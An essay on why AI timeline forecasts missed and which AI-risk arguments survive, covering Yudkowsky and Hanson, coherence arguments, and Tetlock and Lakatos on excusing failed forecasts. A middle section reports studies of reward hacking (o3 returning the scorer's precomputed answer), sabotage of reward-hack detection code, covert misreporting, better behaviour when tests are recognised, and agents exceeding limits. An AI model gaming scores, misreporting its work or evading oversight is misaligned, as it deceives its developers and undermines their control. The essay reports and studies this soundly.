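Displacement is the claim that depends on adoption. People can't lose their jobs to a system that nobody uses, and radiology shows that they may keep their jobs even when a system is widely used. Anyone who expected mass unemployment because of recent test scores should now expect it later and be less sure that it will come at all. Kulveit and colleagues' version, in which people gradually lose influence over institutions that no longer need their work, has no deadline that could be missed. Some of that influence could also be lost without job losses.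 The specialists who read mammograms with the computer's prompts kept their jobs and still signed the reports, but the software was making some of their decisions.

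## Errors about the paradigm

Misjudging the growth of computing power often makes only the date of a forecast wrong, but a wrong assumption about how people will build AI can also undermine the reasons for fearing it. Suppose programmers will one day write an intelligent machine by hand. A few people with the right idea might finish one at any time on ordinary computers, without warning to anyone else. The machine would pursue whatever goal they had typed in, so a careless definition could be fatal. If AI comes from training enormous neural networks instead, it takes new arguments to show that AI could arrive without warning or that a careless definition could be fatal.

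Yudkowsky's early work is a good case for checking this, because he published his plans and dates, and later his reasons for fear.

### A plan to write the program by hand

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how to get from the technology of the time to a smarter-than-human intelligence by building a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

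Yudkowsky had once imagined humanity pooling its computers and programming skill to build AI. In a mailing-list message of January 2001, he wrote that he had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. That August, in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), he listed the first milestones. The parts would work separately, and then together they would produce one "choreographed" thought, with every step worked out in advance by the designers. According to Garfinkel, by 2005 Yudkowsky thought a deeper theory of intelligence might let a very small team of brilliant people succeed.

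Writing down how a machine should think was an old approach, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising it since the 1960s. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, then turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words. Yudkowsky wanted something far more flexible, but he still expected people to design its thinking.

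Nobody has built an AI like that. The systems that were built needed far more computation than he had planned for. A cluster of 100 computers, each doing a billion operations a second, would take about 100,000 years to do the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3.

At first, these assumptions did not make him afraid of AI, and nanotechnology worried him more. He initially planned around the idea that one small team could build AI, and only later made that idea part of his warning.

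### The debate with Hanson

By 2008 Yudkowsky was warning about such a project, and Robin Hanson doubted that one could succeed. Their exchange, which they resumed in person in 2011, makes up most of the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that improves its own tools in secret until it can take over the world. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this approach. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in tools for making tools were enough, his team should have pulled far ahead. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders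 and users.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence had a threshold. Dialling 90% of his phone number correctly, he said, does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Likewise, a chimpanzee is not 90% of a scientist, though its brain has much the same design as a human's. He expected one project to cross the threshold alone, with a machine that could then improve itself in ways people can't improve their own brains. He thought the way to get there was to find bright researchers and leave them to work, not to "throw warm computers at the problem". In Haggstrom's (2013) summary of his view, the resulting machine might be able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

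Large trained networks look more like what Hanson described. Progress has taken huge amounts of data and computing power, and many small improvements by many people. There has been no obvious threshold, since a smaller or less trained network is usually just a worse one. The two men also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies don't swap discoveries with selected rivals, and Hanson answered that Silicon Valley firms accept leaks when staff change jobs because they gain from other firms' leaks. The close race between today's AI companies suggests that leaks matter a lot.

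Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be brain emulations, computer models of scanned human brains, rather than deep learning systems. Nobody has made a brain emulation. He admitted that emulation could produce a sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky feared, because a copy of a brain is useless until it is correct, and then it works as well as a person. He also thought software would stay well behaved, since he wouldn't want to buy a program that occasionally went berserk like a wild chimpanzee. But customers have since paid billions for systems whose makers can't guarantee how they will behave.

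In 2021 Yudkowsky said that deep learning had scaled and generalised faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. So he had expected too much from a small team's insight and too little from large networks. Garfinkel used the debate as evidence of overconfidence, but it is also evidence of a specific mistake about design, which affects some of Yudkowsky's arguments more than others.

### A sudden jump by one project

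One argument for AI danger was that the first project to succeed would be far ahead of everyone else almost at once, so nobody could study its AI in a weaker form and no rival could stop it.

The scenario in which a small team builds AI with little computing power does not fit large trained networks. These networks need data centres, which are hard to hide, and several companies have reached similar levels at similar times. The assumption that such a team could succeed also produced the 2001 dates, so anyone who feared AI mainly because a few programmers might build it unnoticed should have become less afraid.

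Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he identified the main issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a machine gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. A company with a million chips can do this as well as a team in a basement can. This version of the argument is still unresolved. It depends on whether AI research speeds itself up faster than discoveries get harder to find, and METR's measurements at Anthropic bear directly on that question.

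If the leading companies' systems stay close in capability, people will see more failures before any one system is powerful enough to take over. That helps less if every company trains its systems similarly, because the systems may all have the same flaw.

### An agent that maximises a fixed goal

Another argument, about what a very capable AI would want, began with the trouble that inconsistent preferences cause. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can offer it three swaps in a row, collect three pennies, and leave it with the fruit it started with.

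John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if it had a utility function U, a number for how good each outcome is. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

People therefore reasoned that a superintelligence, which wouldn't let anyone exploit it, would look like a maximiser of some utility function. Whatever that function was, the superintelligence could probably increase it by acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching it off. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky opened a 2016 introduction to AI risk with an argument of this kind, called a coherence argument.

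Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the theorem rules out no behaviour at all. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function that equals 1 for every history of the universe in which it makes exactly those twitches, and 0 for every other history. Yet the robot has no use for money or power. To get a dangerous agent, one has to add the assumption that its utility depends on something simple in the outside world, such as the number of paperclips, and that assumption is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

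Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, thinks Yudkowsky goes too far here. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) attributes to him the assumption that a superintelligence would care only about future outcomes. People usually care about how they act as well. Someone can want to be rich and also want not to steal, and an AI might want to finish a task and also want to let people correct it. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky never quite says what Byrnes attributes to him.

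Shah's objection defeats the theorem as an argument for danger even when the program is written by hand, so the theorem's failure doesn't depend on the mistaken paradigm. But the paradigm made the weakness easy to overlook. Programmers who write an AI by hand could give it a utility function, and then nobody would need a theorem to show that it had one. A trained network has no line of code that states its goal. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and the resulting system may be pursuing the score, something that usually went with the score, or nothing in particular.

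The argument therefore has to be restated. Shah himself thought people might build AI that pursues goals because it would be useful, and Carlsmith's second premise is much the same. If companies reward a network for completing long projects, they may produce a system that pursues outcomes persistently, even if its preferences are inconsistent. Researchers can test whether such a system does so at the expense of human control.

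### Writing down what people want

In a talk published in 2017, Nate Soares illustrated a third worry with the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom will never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so fetching another bucket always raises its expected utility slightly, and it floods the workshop. Mickey could add a penalty for flooding, but he would also need penalties for injuring people, wrecking the stairs, and harming anything else he cares about but hadn't thought to mention.

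In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models count against this worry. GPT-4 could read a description of an outcome and judge, about as well as an ordinary person, whether it was acceptable. For example, a user could ask it whether filling a cauldron was worth flooding a workshop. Developers therefore already had something close to the function that had seemed hard to write, and they could inspect its answers. Barnett claimed that one part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand them.

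Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to act on that understanding. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made the point ten years earlier in the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. On this view, an AI could have a good model of human values without sharing them, just as a detective can predict what a murderer wants without wanting it too.

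MIRI's reply is right about what remains difficult, but Barnett has the better reading of the cauldron example. The broom does exactly what its utility function specifies, and the disaster comes from what Mickey left out. Language models have made it much less difficult to specify everything we want. A model that judges ordinary cases well may still misjudge the strange plans that a very capable system might find while searching for a high rating. The larger problem is now whether training makes a system do what it can already recognise as right.

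### What trained systems have done

Researchers can study that problem in existing systems, without assuming a basement project or a fixed utility function. Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model attempted tasks in programming and AI research. The model tried to cheat in about 30% of attempts on one set of research tasks, and in under 1% on a larger set of mostly simpler tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it found the answer the scoring software had already worked out and returned that. METR then asked it ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. The model had cheated even though it could answer Barnett's kind of question correctly.

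In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had started cheating, it also misbehaved in ways they had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had made cheating easier to learn than it normally is, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would do this.

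*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reports tests for deception. OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user or misreporting what it had done, in 13% of its test runs.

By 2026 such behaviour was affecting products. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Companies don't lightly delay a flagship model, so OpenAI probably thought the problem was serious. But a model can exceed its authority by pursuing a task too aggressively, without having any lasting aim of its own. That may also explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

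All this is good evidence that AI systems may pursue aims their developers did not intend, which is the first half of the loss-of-control claim. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because a system that cheats on a programming test hasn't shown that it would resist correction for months or try to take power.

### Where training has worked

Developers have also had success in reducing misbehaviour. After OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. The model still cheated, but it no longer seemed to learn that it was the sort of system that does bad things. In everyday use, most systems do roughly what people ask most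 of the time, and pessimists notice this too. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* wanted to reconsider his estimate of doom after using Anthropic's Claude Code, because it had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction.

The old arguments gave little reason to expect systems this capable to cooperate so much. Someone who was nearly certain that any capable AI would turn on people should therefore have become less certain.

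The size of the reduction depends on why the systems behave well. In the OpenAI and Apollo tests, the trained models more often produced text identifying the situation as a probable test, and models tend to behave better when they classify a situation that way. Part of the fall to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests. Even a true rate of 0.4% is about one run in 250, which would matter for a system that runs millions of times a day.

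Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly decent because they learned to imitate human writing. In his invented example, a network with random weights might produce a hard mathematical proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Training it to predict human text raises that to 0.1%, training on people's ratings raises it to 1%, and rewarding it for correct answers raises it to 30%. Imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. The system also picks up human habits through imitation, and people who are kind in writing are seldom hiding a plan to betray someone.

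Rewarding results, by contrast, favours whatever works, including lying. Byrnes expects more deception if developers come to rely more on this kind of training. His account fits the cheating that METR found in o3, which OpenAI had trained heavily in this way.

### If language models are the wrong route

Today's forecasters may also have the paradigm wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, said before leaving Meta that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls his opinion "more or less consensus". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects someone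 to find a new design that is as big an improvement over today's as today's was over the one before. But the publication Transformer notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

If LeCun is right, a timeline extrapolated from language models gives a date for something these models will never do, and the real date is probably later. Many people conclude that they needn't worry yet, but Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) that this doesn't follow, because the new paradigm could arrive soon.

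He estimates how soon with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If the last big advance came T years ago, a common version of the rule gives

P(the next one takes more than t years) = T / (T + t)

The transformer, the design behind language models, dates from 2017, so T is nine years. The median wait for something equally important is nine more years, and there is a 25% chance that it takes three years or less. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, and there is a 25% chance that it takes about five years or less. Many people who think language models are enough for AGI expect it in three to five years, so Alexander concludes that even LeCun's supporters should take those dates seriously.

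The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Alexander compares an early possibility for one side with the typical expectation of the other, and anyone LeCun persuades should still move their median several years later. The rule also depends on how big the missing advance is. If AGI needed something as basic as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s, the median wait would be about 70 years. Alexander thinks this is unlikely because the brain is itself a neural network. LeCun expects to stay within deep learning, while Marcus wants to combine it with something else.

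The waits between past advances have varied a lot. By Alexander's dates, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, and modern deep learning. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait about nine more years, but the actual wait was 34. Under the formula, a wait that long has about a one-in-five chance. Alexander answers that AI now has far more researchers, and that a new method wouldn't have to wait for computing power, as the transformer did, because companies already own the chips.

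Alexander also argues that companies adopt a new paradigm when adding computing power to the old one stops improving results. If language models stall, the companies will try the alternatives they already know about, and after a few months of confusion progress will continue from where it stopped. Extrapolating from language models would then give about the right date even if LeCun is right about the models, but only if one of the known alternatives works. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argued instead that short timelines are only plausible because of language models, so if those failed there would be no particular reason to expect a replacement within ten years. Another replied that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs only about $200,000, so far more people can afford to try.

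Even if Alexander is right about the date, the new systems may behave differently from language models. Byrnes expects an AI that learns as the brain does, from rewards and without imitating text, so he thinks Claude's good behaviour is no evidence of how it would behave. He thinks it would watch people as a hunter watches animals, learning what they want without coming to share it. Some of the worrying evidence from language models might not apply to the new systems either, if it comes from habits the models picked up from human writing. Evidence of reward hacking probably would apply, because reward hacking also occurs in systems that never saw any text. Byrnes mentions a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

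The cauldron problem could also return. Developers write reward functions in code, so an AI that gets its aims only from rewards would again depend on what they remembered to include. LeCun has proposed systems that plan how to meet objectives people give them, including safety limits. He thinks this would make the systems easier to control, but someone would still have to specify the limits.

Byrnes also thinks someone may yet build human-level AI in a basement. He argues that the brain's design has to fit in the human genome, which takes up less than a gigabyte, a fact Yudkowsky also used against Hanson. Byrnes guesses that once someone understands how the brain learns, they could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. One reader objected that a brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up some 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming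 card. If Byrnes is right, governments that watch for dangerous AI by counting chips in data centres could miss it.

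## Whether a diagnosis made after the fact can be trusted

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and Hinton explained his own mistake about radiologists. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, explained what had gone wrong with Bio Anchors. They all think AI is dangerous, and none of them found a mistake that made them much less worried. A sceptic can object that this was bound to happen, because a timeline has so many parts that anyone who wants to keep a danger claim can blame the miss on a part that doesn't affect it. Sceptics, in turn, are tempted to blame every miss on the forecaster's judgement.

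If people always explain a missed timeline by the cause that suits them, asking whether the timeline and a danger claim share an error will only confirm the opinion they started with.

### How experts explain their failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes many such excuses from political experts in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His study covered 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, according to a summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). For each question, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. Collins reports in a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that the experts barely did better than someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance.

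When a forecast failed, the experts had several ways to defend the thinking behind it:

- They were just off on timing, and the event would still happen.
- It had almost happened.
- They had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry.
- Something outside the theory had interfered, or the conditions they had attached to the forecast never held.
- Politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much.

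Experts who had made vague forecasts hardly needed to defend them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context.

These defences were common on the left and the right, but some experts relied on them more than others. Tetlock divided the experts by their style of thinking. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big theory, while foxes combine many small ideas and doubt grand ones. His 2002 chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, reports that experts who strongly preferred simple, final explanations were more overconfident and clung more to their old beliefs. Hedgehogs also tend to have followers, and Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that these supporters help them think of excuses.

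He also measured how far experts changed their minds after a surprise. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory under which a government has an 80% chance of surviving, while under the rival theory it has a 20% chance. If the government falls, the expert's confidence in the theory should drop to 37%. According to Collins, foxes made about 59% of the change they should have, and hedgehogs 19%. Here, a fox would end up at about 50% and a hedgehog at 64%. In some exercises the hedgehogs changed their confidence in the wrong direction.

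An expert's defence of a wrong forecast is sometimes true. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%, so an expert who had expected it to leave could fairly call that a near miss. But experts who excused their own near misses almost never excused anyone else's. When Tetlock changed the scoring to allow for near misses and right mistakes, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

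People who use the "right mistake" defence also confuse a forecast with a decision. Someone who called for urgent preparation before a predicted date that has since passed may have been right that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. That could justify the preparation even if the probability they gave was far too high.

Hedgehogs also made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, including the civil war in Yugoslavia, although many more of their predictions failed. A warning about AI is the sort of prediction that a hedgehog might get right when everyone else gets it wrong. Evidence that its supporters make excuses is a reason to check those excuses, but it can't show that the warning is false.

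### Lakatos's test

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such repairs in 1970. He called changing an auxiliary assumption to save a theory from a failed prediction progressive if the changed version makes new predictions and some of them come true. If the change only accounts for the failure, and the next failure needs another change, the theory is degenerating.

The planet that astronomers proposed to explain the path of Uranus passed this test. In 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of the position that Urbain Le Verrier had calculated. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun, to explain why Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path. Before anyone had looked, this idea was about as reasonable as Neptune had been. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit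 with a new theory of gravity.

The same test applies to timelines. If a forecaster blames a miss on chip factories that opened late, AI should improve quickly once they open, and companies that already had enough chips should have been less delayed. If the forecaster gives a later date without explaining the miss, the new forecast predicts only that the event is still to come. I. J. Good's forecasts moved this way. Muehlhauser found that in 1962 Good guessed an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and that by 1970 he had moved the date back sixteen years, expecting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

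Lakatos set no deadline for a repair to succeed. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, the test never gives anyone a reason to abandon a theory, since the successful prediction may always come next year. Lakatos accepted that people could reasonably stay with a losing theory, provided they kept its record public and didn't deny how bad it was. This is good advice for researchers choosing what to work on, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI needs an answer sooner.

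The test also applies only to the part of the theory that makes the predictions. If a corrected timeline gets the next three years right, its inputs are probably better than the old ones, and there is less reason to suspect the forecaster's judgement. But its accuracy wouldn't show that the AI will be dangerous when it comes.

### Why the forecasts of 1957 to 1970 failed

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made forecasts long enough ago that people can compare the explanations for their failure with what happened later.

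Some of the forecasts are less clear than their reputation suggests. In 1957 Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. He also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people do, but gave no date beyond "in a visible future". Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The most extreme forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied having said it, so anyone explaining why that forecast failed may be explaining something a journalist made up. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, including its description of a robot that could roam the moon for months,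 when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor.

Not all computer scientists shared Simon and Minsky's expectations. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Still, the chess forecast failed in 1967, and the generation Minsky said it would take to solve AI ended in the 1990s with the problem far from solved. There were four competing explanations for these misses.

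Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, blamed weak hardware. He argued in the 1970s that computers had far less power than the parts of an animal's nervous system that do similar work. This explanation fits chess well. A position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves, five for each side, means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or about 3 × 10¹⁵. IBM's Deep Blue, which in 1997 became the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion, examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, checking every sequence would take about five months. But programmers in Simon's time already knew a shortcut that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. At best, it cuts the search to about half a second. Once programmers had the shortcut, much of the remaining delay came from waiting for faster machines.

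Hardware did not explain the whole miss. In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's power at about 10 trillion operations a second, and the fastest supercomputers had passed that by 2002 without producing anything like human intelligence. Better evidence for his view that AI depended on hardware came in 2012 from AlexNet, an image-recognition system trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Researchers had worked out its learning method by the 1980s, but it needed more powerful computers.

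John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, blamed missing ideas. In 1977 he said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. New ideas did matter, including better ways to train networks with many layers and, in 2017, the transformer. But a diagnosis of missing ideas is so broad that almost any successful method would have confirmed it, and McCarthy himself had worked mainly on a different approach, getting machines to reason in formal logic. Ideas alone would also not have been enough, because a 1970 computer that did a million operations a second would have needed about ten billion years to train GPT-3.

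James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who reviewed AI for the British government's research council in 1973, blamed combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a toy problem by trying combinations fails on a real one because the number of combinations grows too quickly. He was right about the programs of his day. The same explosion made the methods that had worked in chess fail in Go, which has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Then in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, using trained networks to choose which few moves to examine. Lighthill had not expected learning to offer a way around the explosion.

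Hubert Dreyfus blamed the whole approach, arguing in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that people don't think by following explicit rules, so researchers would not get intelligence by writing more of them. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers who dismissed the report, but after reading it he thought it was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Researchers kept trying the rule-based approach for decades. By 1986 one rule-based program was saving the computer company DEC an estimated $40 million a year by configuring orders, but it could do nothing else. From 1984 Douglas Lenat's Cyc project spent decades writing down common-sense knowledge by hand but never produced general intelligence.

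Dreyfus often wrote that "digital computers" couldn't do something when he meant computers programmed with rules. Taken literally, he was wrong, since today's neural networks run on digital computers. He was right that the rule-based approach would fail, but he didn't know which approach would succeed, since he later doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do.

The mathematician Claude Shannon came closer to that. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns might require a machine in which no single component had a simple job that anyone could describe, which fairly describes a neural network. Two years later he wrote that simulating nerve cells had a long-range future but would probably not produce spectacular results for a decade or two. Those results took five decades. Minsky may have contributed to the delay, because his 1969 book with Seymour Papert proved that simple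 networks had severe limits, and funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing.

After each man made his case, it took 36 years to get good evidence for Moravec's explanation, 43 to see how much Lighthill's explained, and 47 to be fairly sure that Dreyfus was right about rules. The explanations also turned out to fit together. The rule-based approach failed, its replacement needed new ideas and far more computing power, and the replacement reduced the search problem. Correcting only one of the mistakes in 1970 would not have rescued the forecasts. These four men also put little weight on another cause, the lack of training data. AlexNet learned from more than a million labelled photographs, and nobody in 1970 had anything like that.

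### Telling a diagnosis from an excuse

It is impractical to wait 47 years to find out whether the explanation for a missed AI timeline is right, but some checks are available much sooner.

Dreyfus and Shannon stated their doubts before Simon's chess date had passed, so they could not have invented them to explain the failure. A forecaster can help guard against invented explanations by publishing a forecast for each part of the timeline. Bio Anchors does this well. Cotra published her figure for algorithmic progress in 2020 and warned that she had researched it less than the other main parts, so Alexander did not have to look for a convenient explanation afterward. AI 2027 also gave dated figures for R&D uplift, though the group lowered its estimate of the starting level only after publishing the scenario.

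Another check is to score the corrected model's predictions against events that nobody knew about when the correction was made. This has hardly begun for Bio Anchors. The corrected model implies that effective compute will keep growing about elevenfold a year, and people can test that by measuring the growth in 2027 and 2028.

AI 2027's correction has come closer to being tested. If the scenario was right about how fast uplift (AI's contribution to research) would grow and wrong only about its starting level, uplift should have stayed eight or nine months behind schedule. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the lag had disappeared by October 2026, so the diagnosis may have been too simple. However, METR's range was wide enough that uplift could still have been well behind.

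A cause that excuses a miss in one direction should also count in the other. Tetlock's experts failed this check when they claimed near misses only for themselves. If a wrong starting level explains why 2025 was slower than AI 2027 predicted, it could also explain a rapid 2026, and the group shouldn't treat that speed as confirmation of everything else in the scenario. People who describe Cotra's late date as one bad input in a good model should accept the same excuse from a sceptic whose date was too late for the same reason. Someone who calls Simon's chess forecast thirty years early but basically sound has to let a sceptic say that mass unemployment, or a slowdown in AI, is taking longer than expected.

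A diagnosis is easier to trust when the person making it has no stake in the result. Alexander was not defending his own model when he wrote about Bio Anchors, but he had warned about AI for years. The AI Futures Project graded itself, although it preferred the less flattering of its two figures for overall pace. Muehlhauser's opinion of Dreyfus is more convincing because he had expected to reach the opposite conclusion. But he admits he can't know what he would have thought of Dreyfus's report without fifty years of hindsight.

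Outsiders make mistakes too, and an outsider without detailed knowledge of the subject may make different ones from an insider. Lighthill did not work in AI and had no forecast to protect. He correctly identified what was wrong with existing programs, but those faults were not enough to show that the field had little to offer. His report became the basis for ending British government support for AI research at all but two universities.

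The last check is whether the forecaster's estimate of danger can change. A forecaster can say in advance which explanations of a miss would lower the estimate, and by roughly how much. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did this for events before 2030. Kokotajlo's sense of urgency passes this check because it changed with his dates during 2026. But he thought throughout the year that the problem of controlling advanced AI was unsolved. He may have been right that nothing in the misses affected that problem, but someone whose mind could not be changed would have said the same thing. To show that his view could change, he would have to name a result that would make him think control was easier.

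### When several causes fit

These checks often leave more than one possible cause. In 1975 a careful reader could have found weak hardware, missing ideas, combinatorial explosion and a mistaken approach all plausible, and no experiment at the time would have distinguished between them. Forecasters face a similar problem with the AI of 2025, which may have disappointed because it contributed less to research than they thought, because experiments had to wait for chips, or because it was less capable than its good test scores suggested.

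In that case the reader should divide the blame among the causes and lower the probability of the danger claim by the average of the reductions each cause would justify. Suppose that in 1975 the reader gave a 20% probability to the claim that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion that people could not control. (Good had predicted the explosion, but not the loss of control.) Weak hardware or missing ideas would delay the explosion without making it less likely to happen eventually, so if either was the cause, the reader would stay at 20%. Combinatorial explosion would make the claim less likely, since a machine looking for a better design also has to search a huge number of possibilities. A mistaken approach would too, because a machine built from rules might be no better than its programmers at writing rules that produce intelligence. If either of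 these was the cause, the reader might drop to 10%.

If the harmless causes together get half the weight, the harmful ones 40%, and causes that nobody has thought of the remaining 10%, with the claim at 15% under those, the new estimate is

0.5 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.1 × 15% = 15.5%

The reader's confidence has fallen by about a quarter. It would not have fallen for someone who insisted that weak hardware caused the miss, and it would have fallen by half for someone convinced by Dreyfus.

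Choosing the weights is hard because each cause can seem likely once you picture it. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, then asked about the separate ways it might break up or stay together. Their answers to the simple question added up to 100%, but Collins reports that their probabilities for the detailed scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. A reader who lists ten causes of a missed timeline and judges them one at a time will probably also give them a total above 100%. Scaling the numbers down fixes the sum, but when the foxes did this, their forecasts became no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

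It is therefore better to group the causes only by how they would affect the danger claim, as in the example. The reader in 1975 did not need to choose between Moravec's and McCarthy's explanations, because neither affected that claim. The choice between Moravec's and Dreyfus's explanations did matter, so the reader should have spent any remaining effort on that choice.

Combining several people's weights may also help. In Tetlock's study, the hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of the individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. Averaging works only if people make different errors. Ten members of the same AI safety group, or ten of its regular critics, may all favour the same cause, and averaging their answers would make the reader more confident without making the answer much better.
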